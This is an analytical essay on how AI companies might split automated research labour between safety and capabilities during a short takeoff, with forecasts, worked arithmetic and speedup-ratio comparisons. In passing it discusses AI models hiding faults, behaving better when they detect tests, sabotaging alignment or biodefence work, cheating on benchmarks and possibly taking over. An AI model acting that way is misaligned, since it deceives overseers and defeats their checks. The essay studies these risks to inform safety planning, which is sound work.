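# Dividing automated AI research labour between alignment and capabilities in the last stage before highly capable AI

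## What crunch time is and what has to be divided

AI companies use their own models for a growing part of AI research, including writing code, running experiments and, increasingly, suggesting which experiment to run next. This labour can go to capability research, which improves what AI systems can do, or to safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Alignment research is a branch of safety research that tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended. Crunch time is the period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research but is still under human control. During this period, a company could have the equivalent of many thousands of skilled researchers running on its own chips, and would have to decide how many of them work on safety.

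Ajeya Cotra described crunch time in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Cotra had led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and has since joined METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. In her account, the period begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading AI company, or at all of them. It ends when superintelligence arrives, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could easily take over the world. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarises her view of the period's length as "perhaps a year or less". The period is short because AI would speed up research so much that advances people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might take one or two, or even six months.

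The start of crunch time is less clear-cut than the definition suggests. Cotra thinks AI should help with safety as soon as it usefully can, and she does not regard crunch time as wholly special. But she expects tasks that had resisted automation to become much easier to automate then, just as time to use the results runs short.

### Milestones along the way

Forecasters have tried to define the period more precisely using capability milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, separates two skills that AI research requires. Coding is needed to build experiments, and research taste is the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from their results. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define the Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human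 software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, also has research taste and makes human AI researchers obsolete. Top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

The formal models of this subject mostly cover the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. This period overlaps with crunch time but doesn't match it exactly. The event Cotra uses to mark the start of crunch time requires research taste, so it falls closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher than to the Automated Coder. Crunch time could also end after the takeoff period, because humans might still control an AI that outperforms every expert.

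In October 2025, Cotra expected top-expert-dominating AI in the early 2030s. Other forecasts have since moved earlier. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They had just seen METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

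### The plan to use AI to make AI safe

According to Cotra, the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve relying more and more on AI systems to make later systems safe as AI improves, though some are more explicit about this than others. In her version, early systems that automate research help people control and align the next generation, which then helps with the one after it, and so on. For this to work, the companies would have to move as much AI labour as they can out of capability research once the acceleration begins.

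Cotra grants that many people who worry about AI dismiss this idea, which sounds circular, but she points to earlier technologies that helped counter the dangers they created. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but police forces got cars too. Computers made hacking possible, and they also allow automated searches for the weaknesses that hackers exploit. She worries that the window is narrow for AI, whereas societies had decades to adjust to cars.

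The plan makes sense only if people can see the window approaching and it lasts at least six months or a year even without a drastic slowdown. If an AI passed some threshold of generality and became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to redirect AI labour. AI must also develop abilities in a helpful order. An AI that was brilliant at improving other AIs but poor at everything else would shorten the time available without contributing to safety. Cotra is somewhat reassured that much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so skill at one should carry over to the other.

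Nobody will know at first whether the earliest AI systems that automate research are aligned, so developers will have to check the systems' work. Checking everything slows the research down, but developers who check too little give the AIs the power to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that control techniques, which limit the harm a possibly hostile system can do, will still make early systems useful.

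She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because the companies never redirect much labour. When she spoke, they had given no figures for how much they intended to redirect, and competitors would be pressing them hard. She imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people that assigns perhaps 100 of them to safety. That might still be more than the human safety staff it had before, but it would be very little compared with how fast everything else was moving.

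### One pool of chips

These AI researchers exist only while chips run them, so the resource a company has to divide is compute, meaning chips and the running time on them. The amount is fixed in any given month. Some of it goes to training runs, in which chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust a model's internal numbers until a new model results. Some goes to experiments, which are smaller runs that test an idea before the company commits a large training run to it. Some runs the AI researchers themselves. A company can easily duplicate the file that contains a trained model, but every AI researcher copy, one running instance doing research, needs chips for as long as it works. The rest serves customers, who bring in the revenue that pays for more chips.

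An hour of chip time used for one of these purposes can't be used for the other three. Cotra raises this point when she considers whether an outside foundation could buy AI labour for protective work during crunch time. A company might agree to sell, but at a very high price, because it could otherwise use the same compute to train a more powerful model. A company's own safety team also uses compute that could have gone to that training, even if nobody is billed for it.

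The uses also depend on each other. In the AI Futures Project's model, further gains in automated coding matter less as a company runs short of compute for experiments, because the copies can write test code faster than the chips can run the tests. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues also changed the model so that a better training method yields a better AI only after a training run has applied it, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecasts. Human effort matters less as automation spreads. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expect that if AI systems build their own successors, the pace of progress will depend entirely on available compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms.

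### Three choices that people often confuse

People discussing crunch time tend to conflate how a company splits its compute, how it splits its AI labour, and how fast it advances. The first two can differ. For example, a company could assign half of its AI researcher copies to safety but give those copies a tenth of its compute for experiments.

| Use of compute | Share of all compute | Part of this use that goes to safety | Safety compute as a share of all compute |
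|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | none | 0% |
| Experiments | 25% | one tenth | 2.5% |
| AI researcher copies | 15% | one half | 7.5% |
| Serving customers | 20% | none | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 10% |

This developer could truthfully announce that half of its AI researchers work on safety. An auditor could also truthfully report that a tenth of its compute goes to safety, or a quarter if the auditor counted only experiments and researcher copies. A safety share therefore means little unless readers know what it is a share of. An even split of labour can also hide a very uneven split of compute. There are as many safety copies as capability copies, but the safety copies have one ninth of the experiment compute, so many of them will be waiting for results if their work depends on experiments.

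Neither split determines the speed of advance. A developer could slow down without changing either one by postponing its next training run and letting customers use the chips in the meantime. It could also raise the safety share steeply and still speed up. For example, if its total AI labour doubles while the safety share of that labour goes from 10% to 40%, capability labour grows by a third, from 90 units to 120.

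Cotra treats a pause as a matter of degree, measured by the share of AI labour that goes into making AI better and more plentiful. She puts the default path at almost 100% and a full pause at 0%, and a company or a society could choose any point in between. If a clear warning came that the twelve-month version was about to begin, she would want the transition to take ten or twenty years. She would rather see capability rise gradually throughout than stop for a decade and then jump. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This kind of slowing is called pacing. It delays more capable AI without stopping all AI work, and it gives safety researchers more calendar time whatever their share of the labour.

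### A frontier, a range and two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most capable system it has built so far, from its safety range, the levels of capability it knows how to make safe. In his simple picture, safety labour has to keep the top of the safety range above the frontier, all the way up to superintelligence.

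AI labour drives two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI labour advances the frontier, and the more capable AIs that result advance it further. In the safety loop, AIs that are already safe to use help widen the safety range, which gives the developer safe access to more capable AIs that can widen it further. If AI labour goes only to the capability loop, human researchers have to keep up with a frontier that AIs are advancing. In a sequel, *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith also argues for haste, because making superintelligence safe may take a great deal of work and there may be little time to do it.

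The safety loop can succeed by outpacing the capability loop, widening the range fast enough to stay ahead of the frontier. It can also succeed by restraining the capability loop, because AIs could help people judge risks, verify agreements and hold back when they need to. But restraint also limits the safety loop, because safety researchers don't get more capable AIs to work with while the frontier stands still.

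This leads Carlsmith to what he calls the sweet spot, a range of capability in which AIs can radically improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. He argues that if people can hold capability back for only a limited time, they gain more by doing so within this range than before it, because AI labour can then help with safety work. He does not consider the argument decisive, since practising restraint early may make later restraint easier, and a company that races ahead while promising to hold back at the last moment is hard to believe. The range may also be too narrow to use, or may not exist.

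Some people reject the approach outright. As Carlsmith understands their position, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, think humans will first have to enhance their own intelligence, probably under a long global pause. On that view the split hardly matters, because no amount of AI labour would deliver the alignment progress people need.

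Another reader objection to Carlsmith's picture is that separating the frontier from the range makes sense only if the two are mostly independent, or if most interventions move just one of them, and that neither condition seems to hold. Carlsmith concedes that they are not independent but keeps the picture as a deliberate simplification. The objection matters for dividing labour because a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably can widen the range and also give capability researchers a better tool. Classifying all work as either alignment or capabilities will therefore misdescribe some of it.

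### Protective work beyond alignment

Cotra treats alignment as the foundation, but she would also give the redirected labour other work. AIs that are good at spotting software flaws could find and patch those in power grids and weapons systems before attackers find them. In biological defence, they could help detect new pathogens and develop medical countermeasures faster, and with robots they could help manufacture protective equipment. She also hopes for tools that improve collective decisions by helping people establish what is true or find policies most of them could accept. One case she discusses is a negotiated agreement between the United States and China.

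Wiblin suggested to Cotra that alignment is the worst job to give an untrusted AI, and that these other tasks are safer. She disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have as much reason to do badly at biological defence as at alignment research.

Much of this work also needs things that chips cannot supply, such as factories, stockpiles and diplomats who have met before, and Cotra would start on those early. AIs may also be poor at some of the work, since companies train them hardest on coding and AI research. She would use some of the automated research to fill those gaps, for instance by building an AI that is good at biological defence. This is capabilities research with a protective purpose, so anyone measuring the share of research that goes to safety has to decide whether to count it.

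This work competes for compute and AI labour with products that customers will pay for and with development of the next, stronger model. It is an open question what share of these resources should go to protection, at what point in the period, and which other use should get less as a result. Someone must also have the authority to decide, whether each company alone, the leading companies together or a government.

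## How takeoff speed changes the researcher-hours available for safety

The amount of safety work a given share of AI research labour produces depends on the total labour available, which depends on how long takeoff lasts. The takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, could last a few months or many years. Suppose two developers each assign 5% of their AI researchers to safety, but one goes through this period in a third of the time. The faster developer gets a third as much safety work. If researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, tripling its safety share would not make up the difference.

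### Counting researcher-hours

Researcher-hours express research labour as the hours a skilled human would need for the same work. To count them, take each short stretch of the period and multiply the safety share of AI research labour by the number of AI researcher copies and by the work each copy does. Then add up the stretches:

$$H = \int_0^T s(t)\,N(t)\,w(t)\,dt$$

Here *T* is the length of the period, *s* is the safety share, *N* is the number of copies and *w* is the work per copy. A copy that runs around the clock at a skilled human's speed does 168 hours of work a week, a little over four times a 40-hour week. About 12,000 such copies would do as much work as 50,000 human researchers.

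### What sets the number of copies

A company with more chips can run more copies of an AI, but with a fixed number of chips, the amount of AI labour depends on the software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two ways better software helps. It can increase efficiency, which is the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do. It can also increase capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

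Efficiency determines how much labour the chips supply. If a company learns to run the same model on half the compute, it can run twice as many copies. Tadepalli also counts better work with the same compute as a gain in efficiency, so his measure covers both the number of copies and the work per copy. A gain in capability lets the company use its copies on more kinds of task, without adding to their number. This matters a great deal because research tasks depend on one another, so fast coding is of little use if nobody has chosen an experiment worth running.

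Tadepalli's formula for total research output shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough AI labour to match 50,000 more on the tasks AI can do. Under his baseline assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, the company gets the output of about 5,200 researchers if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 25,000 if it can do 80%. Output reaches the full 51,000 only when AI can do about 98% of the tasks. If AI can do only half, even unlimited chips would raise output to no more than about 5,900.

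Adding up copies therefore overstates the labour available early in the takeoff period, when AI can do all the coding but may still be poor at choosing experiments. The gap could close quickly. Tadepalli tracks capability using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. One doubling would take the company in the example from automating half of its research tasks to automating 80%. The share may be lower for safety research than for capability research.

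Efficiency has improved more slowly. In Tadepalli's baseline, the compute needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, AI labour on a fixed stock of chips would take two and a half years to grow tenfold. To reach that within a year, the company would need many more chips or accelerating efficiency gains.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer begins the takeoff period with AI labour equal to 50,000 skilled researchers. This labour grows exponentially to ten times that amount by the end of the period, and 5% of it goes to safety throughout. Over the period, the developer averages the equivalent of about 195,000 researchers, of whom about 9,800 work on safety.

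Safety gets about 14,700 researcher-years if the period lasts 18 months and about 4,900 if it lasts six. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is roughly 29 million and 10 million researcher-hours.

About 60% of the safety labour arrives in the last third of the period and only 13% in the first third. In the 18-month version, safety gets about 1,900 researcher-years in the first six months and 8,700 in the last six. A developer that tripled the safety share to 15% for the last third alone would more than double total safety labour, though late work may be worth less than early work. A developer that relied on AIs for safety research but stopped trusting them two thirds of the way through would lose most of the labour it had planned on.

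Labour might also grow by a larger factor in a fast takeoff, which would make up some of the loss. But to supply 14,700 researcher-years in six months at a 5% share, labour would have to grow about 46-fold instead of tenfold.

### The penalty for working in parallel

So far the example has treated an hour of research as equally useful however many researchers are working at once. Economic models of research often assume that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Tadepalli represents this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter between 0 and 1, and raises research output to that power. A value of 1 means there is no duplication. At one half, the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour, so a team four times as large advances only twice as fast.

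If safety research follows the square root, a developer needs a much larger share to make up for a fast takeoff. A period one third as long requires progress three times as fast to reach the same point, and that takes nine times the labour. The developer in the example would have to raise its safety share from 5% to 45%. Without duplication, 15% would be enough. In general, with λ as the stepping-on-toes parameter and *T* in months, the share that matches 5% over 18 months is

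$$s = 5\% \times \left(\frac{18}{T}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

If λ is 0.7, for example, the six-month period needs a share of 24%. Nobody knows the right value of λ for safety research. Tadepalli cannot isolate it even for AI research in general, because he can infer it from his data only in combination with other quantities.

The penalty also makes it harder for growth in labour to compensate. With the square root, labour would have to grow almost 290-fold in six months for a 5% share to match the slower period.

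### Work that more copies cannot speed up

Some research steps have to wait for earlier results. A team cannot tell whether a new training method stops a model from deceiving people until it has trained a model that way. If the method fails, the team must understand why before designing a better one. A thousand extra copies of an AI researcher could try more methods at once, but they could not use lessons from a test that hasn't finished.

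Long experiments cause similar delays, since a training run may take weeks no matter how quickly AI researchers write the code for it. Unlike adding more copies, making each copy think faster would shorten a long chain of reasoning, but it wouldn't shorten the training run.

People also need time to make decisions, such as whether to abandon an expensive model that has failed a safety test. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online essay, contrasts two pictures of how human and AI work combine. In the additive picture, the two add together, so enough AI labour can make up for a lack of human work. In the multiplicative picture, people direct and judge what the AIs produce, so AI labour is worth more when people understand the subject better. A short takeoff would leave people little time to learn the subject. One reader replied that human expertise would not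 be the limit for long, and would instead work on methods for overseeing AI, which would let developers use stronger models at the same level of risk.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project stresses the importance of calendar time in a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up. A clever misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them, so researchers may lack the quick feedback that helps engineers fix ordinary products. He expects developers to have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart training with a different design. Safety measures may also make training runs longer. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year.

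Kokotajlo finds it plausible that aligned AI researchers could solve the problem in a few years if there were a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed. They would supply a hundred billion researcher-years every calendar year, about seven million times the 18-month total in the worked example. He still allows them a few years, which suggests he sees time, more than the number of researchers, as the main constraint. Someone who thinks most alignment problems show up in quick tests would expect extra researchers to help much more.

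Fixed delays can make a short period unworkable whatever share of labour goes to safety. Suppose safety research has to pause for a total of three months, whether the period lasts 18 months or six. This leaves 15 working months in the long period and three in the short one, so safety research in the short period would have to progress five times as fast to get equally far. If the speed of progress grows with the square root of labour, this takes 25 times as much labour, or 125% of the developer's total.

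But capability researchers also wait for training runs and decisions, so the same delays could lengthen the takeoff period. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead allows for this by setting a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations. He reasons that real AI research has more steps, and more interaction between them, than the model represents.

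### How long the takeoff period may last

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, gave a median of about 1.25 years for the takeoff period. His median for the longer period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, and he gave a 20% chance that it would take ten years or more.

His median dates for the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI were about 2032 and 2035. These dates are three years apart, more than twice his median for the length of the period between them. Both the arrival date and the length of the period have long right tails, so the median of their sum is later than the sum of their medians. Readers who subtract one published date from another can therefore badly overestimate how long a forecaster expects the period to last.

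In an earlier forecast, from December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model, run with Lifland's inputs, gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, because the model left out the possibility that AI would also speed up chip design and manufacturing, and because he thought companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needed less compute for experiments.

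The wide range comes largely from uncertainty about whether AI progress would speed itself up. In 38% of the simulations, better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's boost to research come faster than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved, although more chips and better coding would offset some of that slowdown.

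Fast takeoffs also tend to come early in this model. Among simulations in which AI reached superhuman coding in 2027, 35% had very strong feedback from research taste, with each doubling taking at least about 30% less time than the last, compared with 17% of all simulations. If this pattern holds, developers would have the least time during takeoff when they also had the least time to prepare for it. Kokotajlo is not sure it does, because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute if the Automated Coder arrives late, which could make a late takeoff extremely fast.

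Tadepalli studies the same question with chips and human staff held fixed. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, and if capability grows fast enough that human-only tasks do not hold it back. His central estimate is 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could slow progress further.

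Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and Houlden estimated the same feedback from progress in computer vision. Tadepalli lists their estimate as 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Both central estimates are just above the threshold of one, but both ranges extend well below it, so neither rules out a slow takeoff.

Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of AI research and development to being able to automate all of it. It gives about a 10% chance that this would take less than a year, 30% less than three years and 70% less than ten. This stretch probably begins well before the Automated Coder, so the takeoff period would be shorter. A more recent toy model of his, which Lifland and colleagues cite in November 2026, predicts superintelligence in around a year if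 software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, superintelligence arrives about a year after full coding automation. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, they thought the true pace was closer to 75%.

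In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Unless the Automated Coder already existed when they wrote, that would mean a takeoff of less than 14 months. They inferred from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland's median of 1.25 years predates this surprise and may be too long.

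METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a slower course. Its model has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and does not produce superintelligence by mid-2031. METR also objects that a single input in the larger model, whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but METR published the note in February, before its own findings at Anthropic pointed to much faster progress.

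Halstead doubts the slowest cases for a different reason. He thinks takeoffs of five years or more would be quite unlikely once AI also speeds up hardware research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote a well-known argument for slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz himself is more cautious than the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

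### The share needed across these forecasts

The table shows the constant safety share that would produce the same progress over a longer or shorter period as 5% does over 18 months in the worked example. Labour starts at the same level and grows tenfold in every case.

| Length of period | Forecast at or near this length | Share needed without duplication | Share needed with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
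| 6 months | Halstead's minimum in a quarter of simulations | 15% | 45% |
| 12 months | Lifland: 30% chance of superintelligence sooner | 7.5% | 11% |
| 15 months | Lifland's median for the takeoff period | 6% | 7.2% |
| 18 months | *AI 2027* at 65% of its pace, to superintelligence | 5% | 5% |
| 3 years | Lifland: 60% chance of superintelligence sooner | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 years | Lifland: 80% chance of superintelligence sooner | 0.8% | 0.1% |

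Four of these forecasts run to superintelligence, which comes after the takeoff period ends. In those cases, the takeoff period would be shorter and the share needed would be higher.

Under the square-root assumption, the share needed reaches 100% when the period lasts about four months. In any shorter period, the developer could not match the benchmark even if it stopped all capability research. The benchmark may also be too low, since nobody knows how much safety research is enough. If safety required twice as much progress, every figure in the last column would quadruple. A 12-month period would then need 45% of the labour, and a six-month period would need more labour than the developer has.

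Planning for the median length is therefore risky. A developer that expected 15 months would set safety's share at about 7%. If the period then lasted six months, its safety researchers would make only 40% of the progress it planned. If the period lasted three years, they would make 2.4 times as much as planned, but the developer would give up some capability research. Mowshowitz warns against plans that assume the crucial events will come in 2027 and against plans that assume they won't. A developer could prepare for either a short or a long period by starting with a high share for safety and lowering it if progress turned out to be slow.

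Pacing would also reduce the share needed to match the benchmark. If a developer stretched a six-month period to nine months and its labour still grew tenfold, that share would fall from 45% to 20%.

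## Whether AI speeds up alignment as much as capabilities

A fixed safety share buys less protection if AI helps capability researchers more than it helps safety researchers. The speedup ratio measures that difference. It is the factor by which AI speeds up safety research divided by the factor by which it speeds up capability research:

$$r = \frac{m_s}{m_c}$$

*m<sub>s</sub>* is how many times faster safety research goes with AI than without it, and *m<sub>c</sub>* is the same for capability research, with the split of resources unchanged. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, the ratio *m<sub>s</sub>*/*m<sub>c</sub>* is 0.3. A developer that kept its old split would then make less than a third as much safety progress per capability advance as it would without AI. The AIs doing safety research improve along with the systems they study,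 but this can make a constant 5% share for safety enough only if the ratio stays near 1.

### What a "speedup" can mean

People use "speedup" for a worker's output, the rate of serial labour and the overall pace of progress. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR shows how much these can differ. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, which is a speedup in output. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If AI did nothing for the other half, eight times the code would make each researcher about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as productive.

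The figure of 2.8 is a speedup in serial labour. It is how many times faster all of a company's staff would have to work, at everything they do, for the company to be as well off without AI as it is with it. Kwa's central estimate is slightly lower, at 2.5, because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code the most and some of the extra code may be padding. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

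The overall pace of progress rises by less, because it also depends on compute. Ryan Greenblatt estimated the conversion in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His formula covers algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and other software:

$$\text{algorithmic progress} = (\text{serial labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

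If serial labour and experiment compute both double, research goes twice as fast. If serial labour becomes 5.3 times as fast and experiment compute stays the same, research goes only 2.5 times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Overall AI progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2 times as fast.

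Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds both 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. Doubling the pace of progress would take only 3.7 times the serial labour at 0.7, but about 21 times at 0.3. He reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eight times the serial labour.

In Kwa's example, 2.8 times the serial labour converts to 1.8 times the algorithmic progress and about 1.5 times the overall progress. So the same company could truthfully report a speedup of 8, 2.8 or 1.5.

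Adding copies of AI researchers is different again, because of the penalty for working in parallel. In an online exchange, *Suppose uplift at the start of 2026 was 1.6x*, a developer of the AI Futures Project's model says the model sets the serial speedup to the square root of the parallel one. On that assumption, doubling the pace of progress would take about 28 times as much parallel labour. Another forecaster there uses an exponent between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 0.5. At 0.3, doubling the pace would take about 260 times as much.

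The speedup ratio has to compare the pace of progress in both fields. If AI triples safety researchers' output and doubles the pace of capability progress, safety may still fall behind, because tripling output may not double the pace of safety progress.

### Why capabilities may gain first

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Much of his argument concerns measurement. Capabilities researchers have benchmarks that score a model's coding, mathematics or reasoning. The best models' scores on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, rose from around 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. An AI doing this research can try a change, check the score and keep what works. Companies can also train the AI on the same kind of score, which makes it better at the research.

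Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better as a result. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos model during tests, it found signs of such awareness in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. A good score on an alignment test may therefore be weak evidence that a model is aligned.

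In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that tasks without clear standards of success are more common in alignment research than in capability research. This is because capability researchers can usually train a model, measure it and try again, while alignment researchers cannot safely release a dangerous model to find out whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves.

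Carlsmith draws a finer distinction. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds according to how people judge the results:

- "Number go up" research has a clear quantitative target, such as how accurately a model predicts text. It is the easiest to judge.
- "Normal science" relies on experiments that people must interpret. It is harder to judge, but physics and biology have a good record of getting there.
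- Conceptual research offers no experiment or proof to settle the matter, so people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy is his main example, and he considers it the hardest to judge.

Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Researchers can train a model to cheat less often on a benchmark, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AIs do this kind of work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Carlsmith regards many other alignment experiments as normal science. He also points out that capabilities research requires taste and interpretation as well as work to raise scores. The asymmetry is therefore smaller than the labels "measurable" for capabilities and "unmeasurable" for alignment suggest. It is greatest for conceptual work, such as finding new ways AI could become dangerous or deciding whether a whole safety plan makes sense.

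Lermen thinks alignment has more open questions than capabilities research does. Researchers still disagree, for example, about what it means for a system to be aligned, or what it should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions. AI has so far helped more with engineering than with research judgement, as Anthropic said of Mythos in April 2026. A field that mostly needs to build and run things will benefit from engineering help sooner than one that still has to work out what to build.

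Some evidence suggests that AI is improving unevenly in this way. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that showed faster progress mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but not at other valuable work. If that happened, capability research could speed up while conceptual alignment research continued at nearly the same pace.

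Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to build tools and training data for automating capability research than alignment research, because they can sell more capable models. Carlsmith notes that AI generally does better at tasks people have worked hard to make it good at. Alignment is also a young field, so AI has few experts to give it feedback and few examples of excellent work to learn from.

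Commercial pressure could help alignment too, since AIs that flatter their users or cheat on tests are also bad at capability research, biology and business strategy. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard to fix these faults. He worries that AIs may automate capability research well before the other sciences, in which case the fixes could come too late in the takeoff period.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper on automated alignment research, gives a different reason to expect a low ratio. It argues that the field's main constraint is a lack of institutional capacity, so alignment research will not automatically speed up as AI becomes more capable. On this view, forecasters are wrong to expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months.

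### A forecast for ten research areas

Jan Wehner tried to quantify these differences in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*. He asked in what order ten research areas, five in safety and five in capabilities, would reach a tenfold speedup over today's pace. He did not try to forecast dates.

Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI could speed it up more easily. The quality of feedback and the extent to which labour matters more than compute were each weighted 2.5. The balance between engineering and new insight was weighted 1.5, and the length of tasks 1. Commercial incentives, the availability of training data and the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage the work had smaller weights. He skimmed papers and AI-written reports on each area before scoring it, then averaged his scores with those of three chatbots,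 giving his own more weight.

| Research area | Field | Quality of feedback | Labour matters more than compute | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
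| Dangerous-capability tests | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

Agent scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight covers ways to supervise AIs whose work people struggle to check.

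Capability areas average 6.45 and safety areas 5.21, so Wehner expects most capability areas to reach a tenfold speedup first. He makes an exception for better algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, because testing them takes so much compute. Three safety areas score higher. A reader added that AI control and dangerous-capability tests also benefit from a large quantity of work, which AIs can supply cheaply.

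These scores rank the speedups but do not measure how far apart they will be. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and says his conclusions are sensitive to weights he is unsure about. He also left out how well each kind of work divides among many researchers, which matters a lot when the extra labour consists of AI copies.

### The case that safety gains more

The opposing argument is that a shortage of compute could limit capability research more than safety research. A new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, so researchers eventually have to test it at scale. If AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips, capability researchers will have far more ideas than they can test. Safety researchers whose work needs less compute could use more of the extra labour. In Wehner's table, the safety areas average 8.1 out of 10 for how much they depend on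 labour rather than compute, compared with 4.5 for the capability areas.

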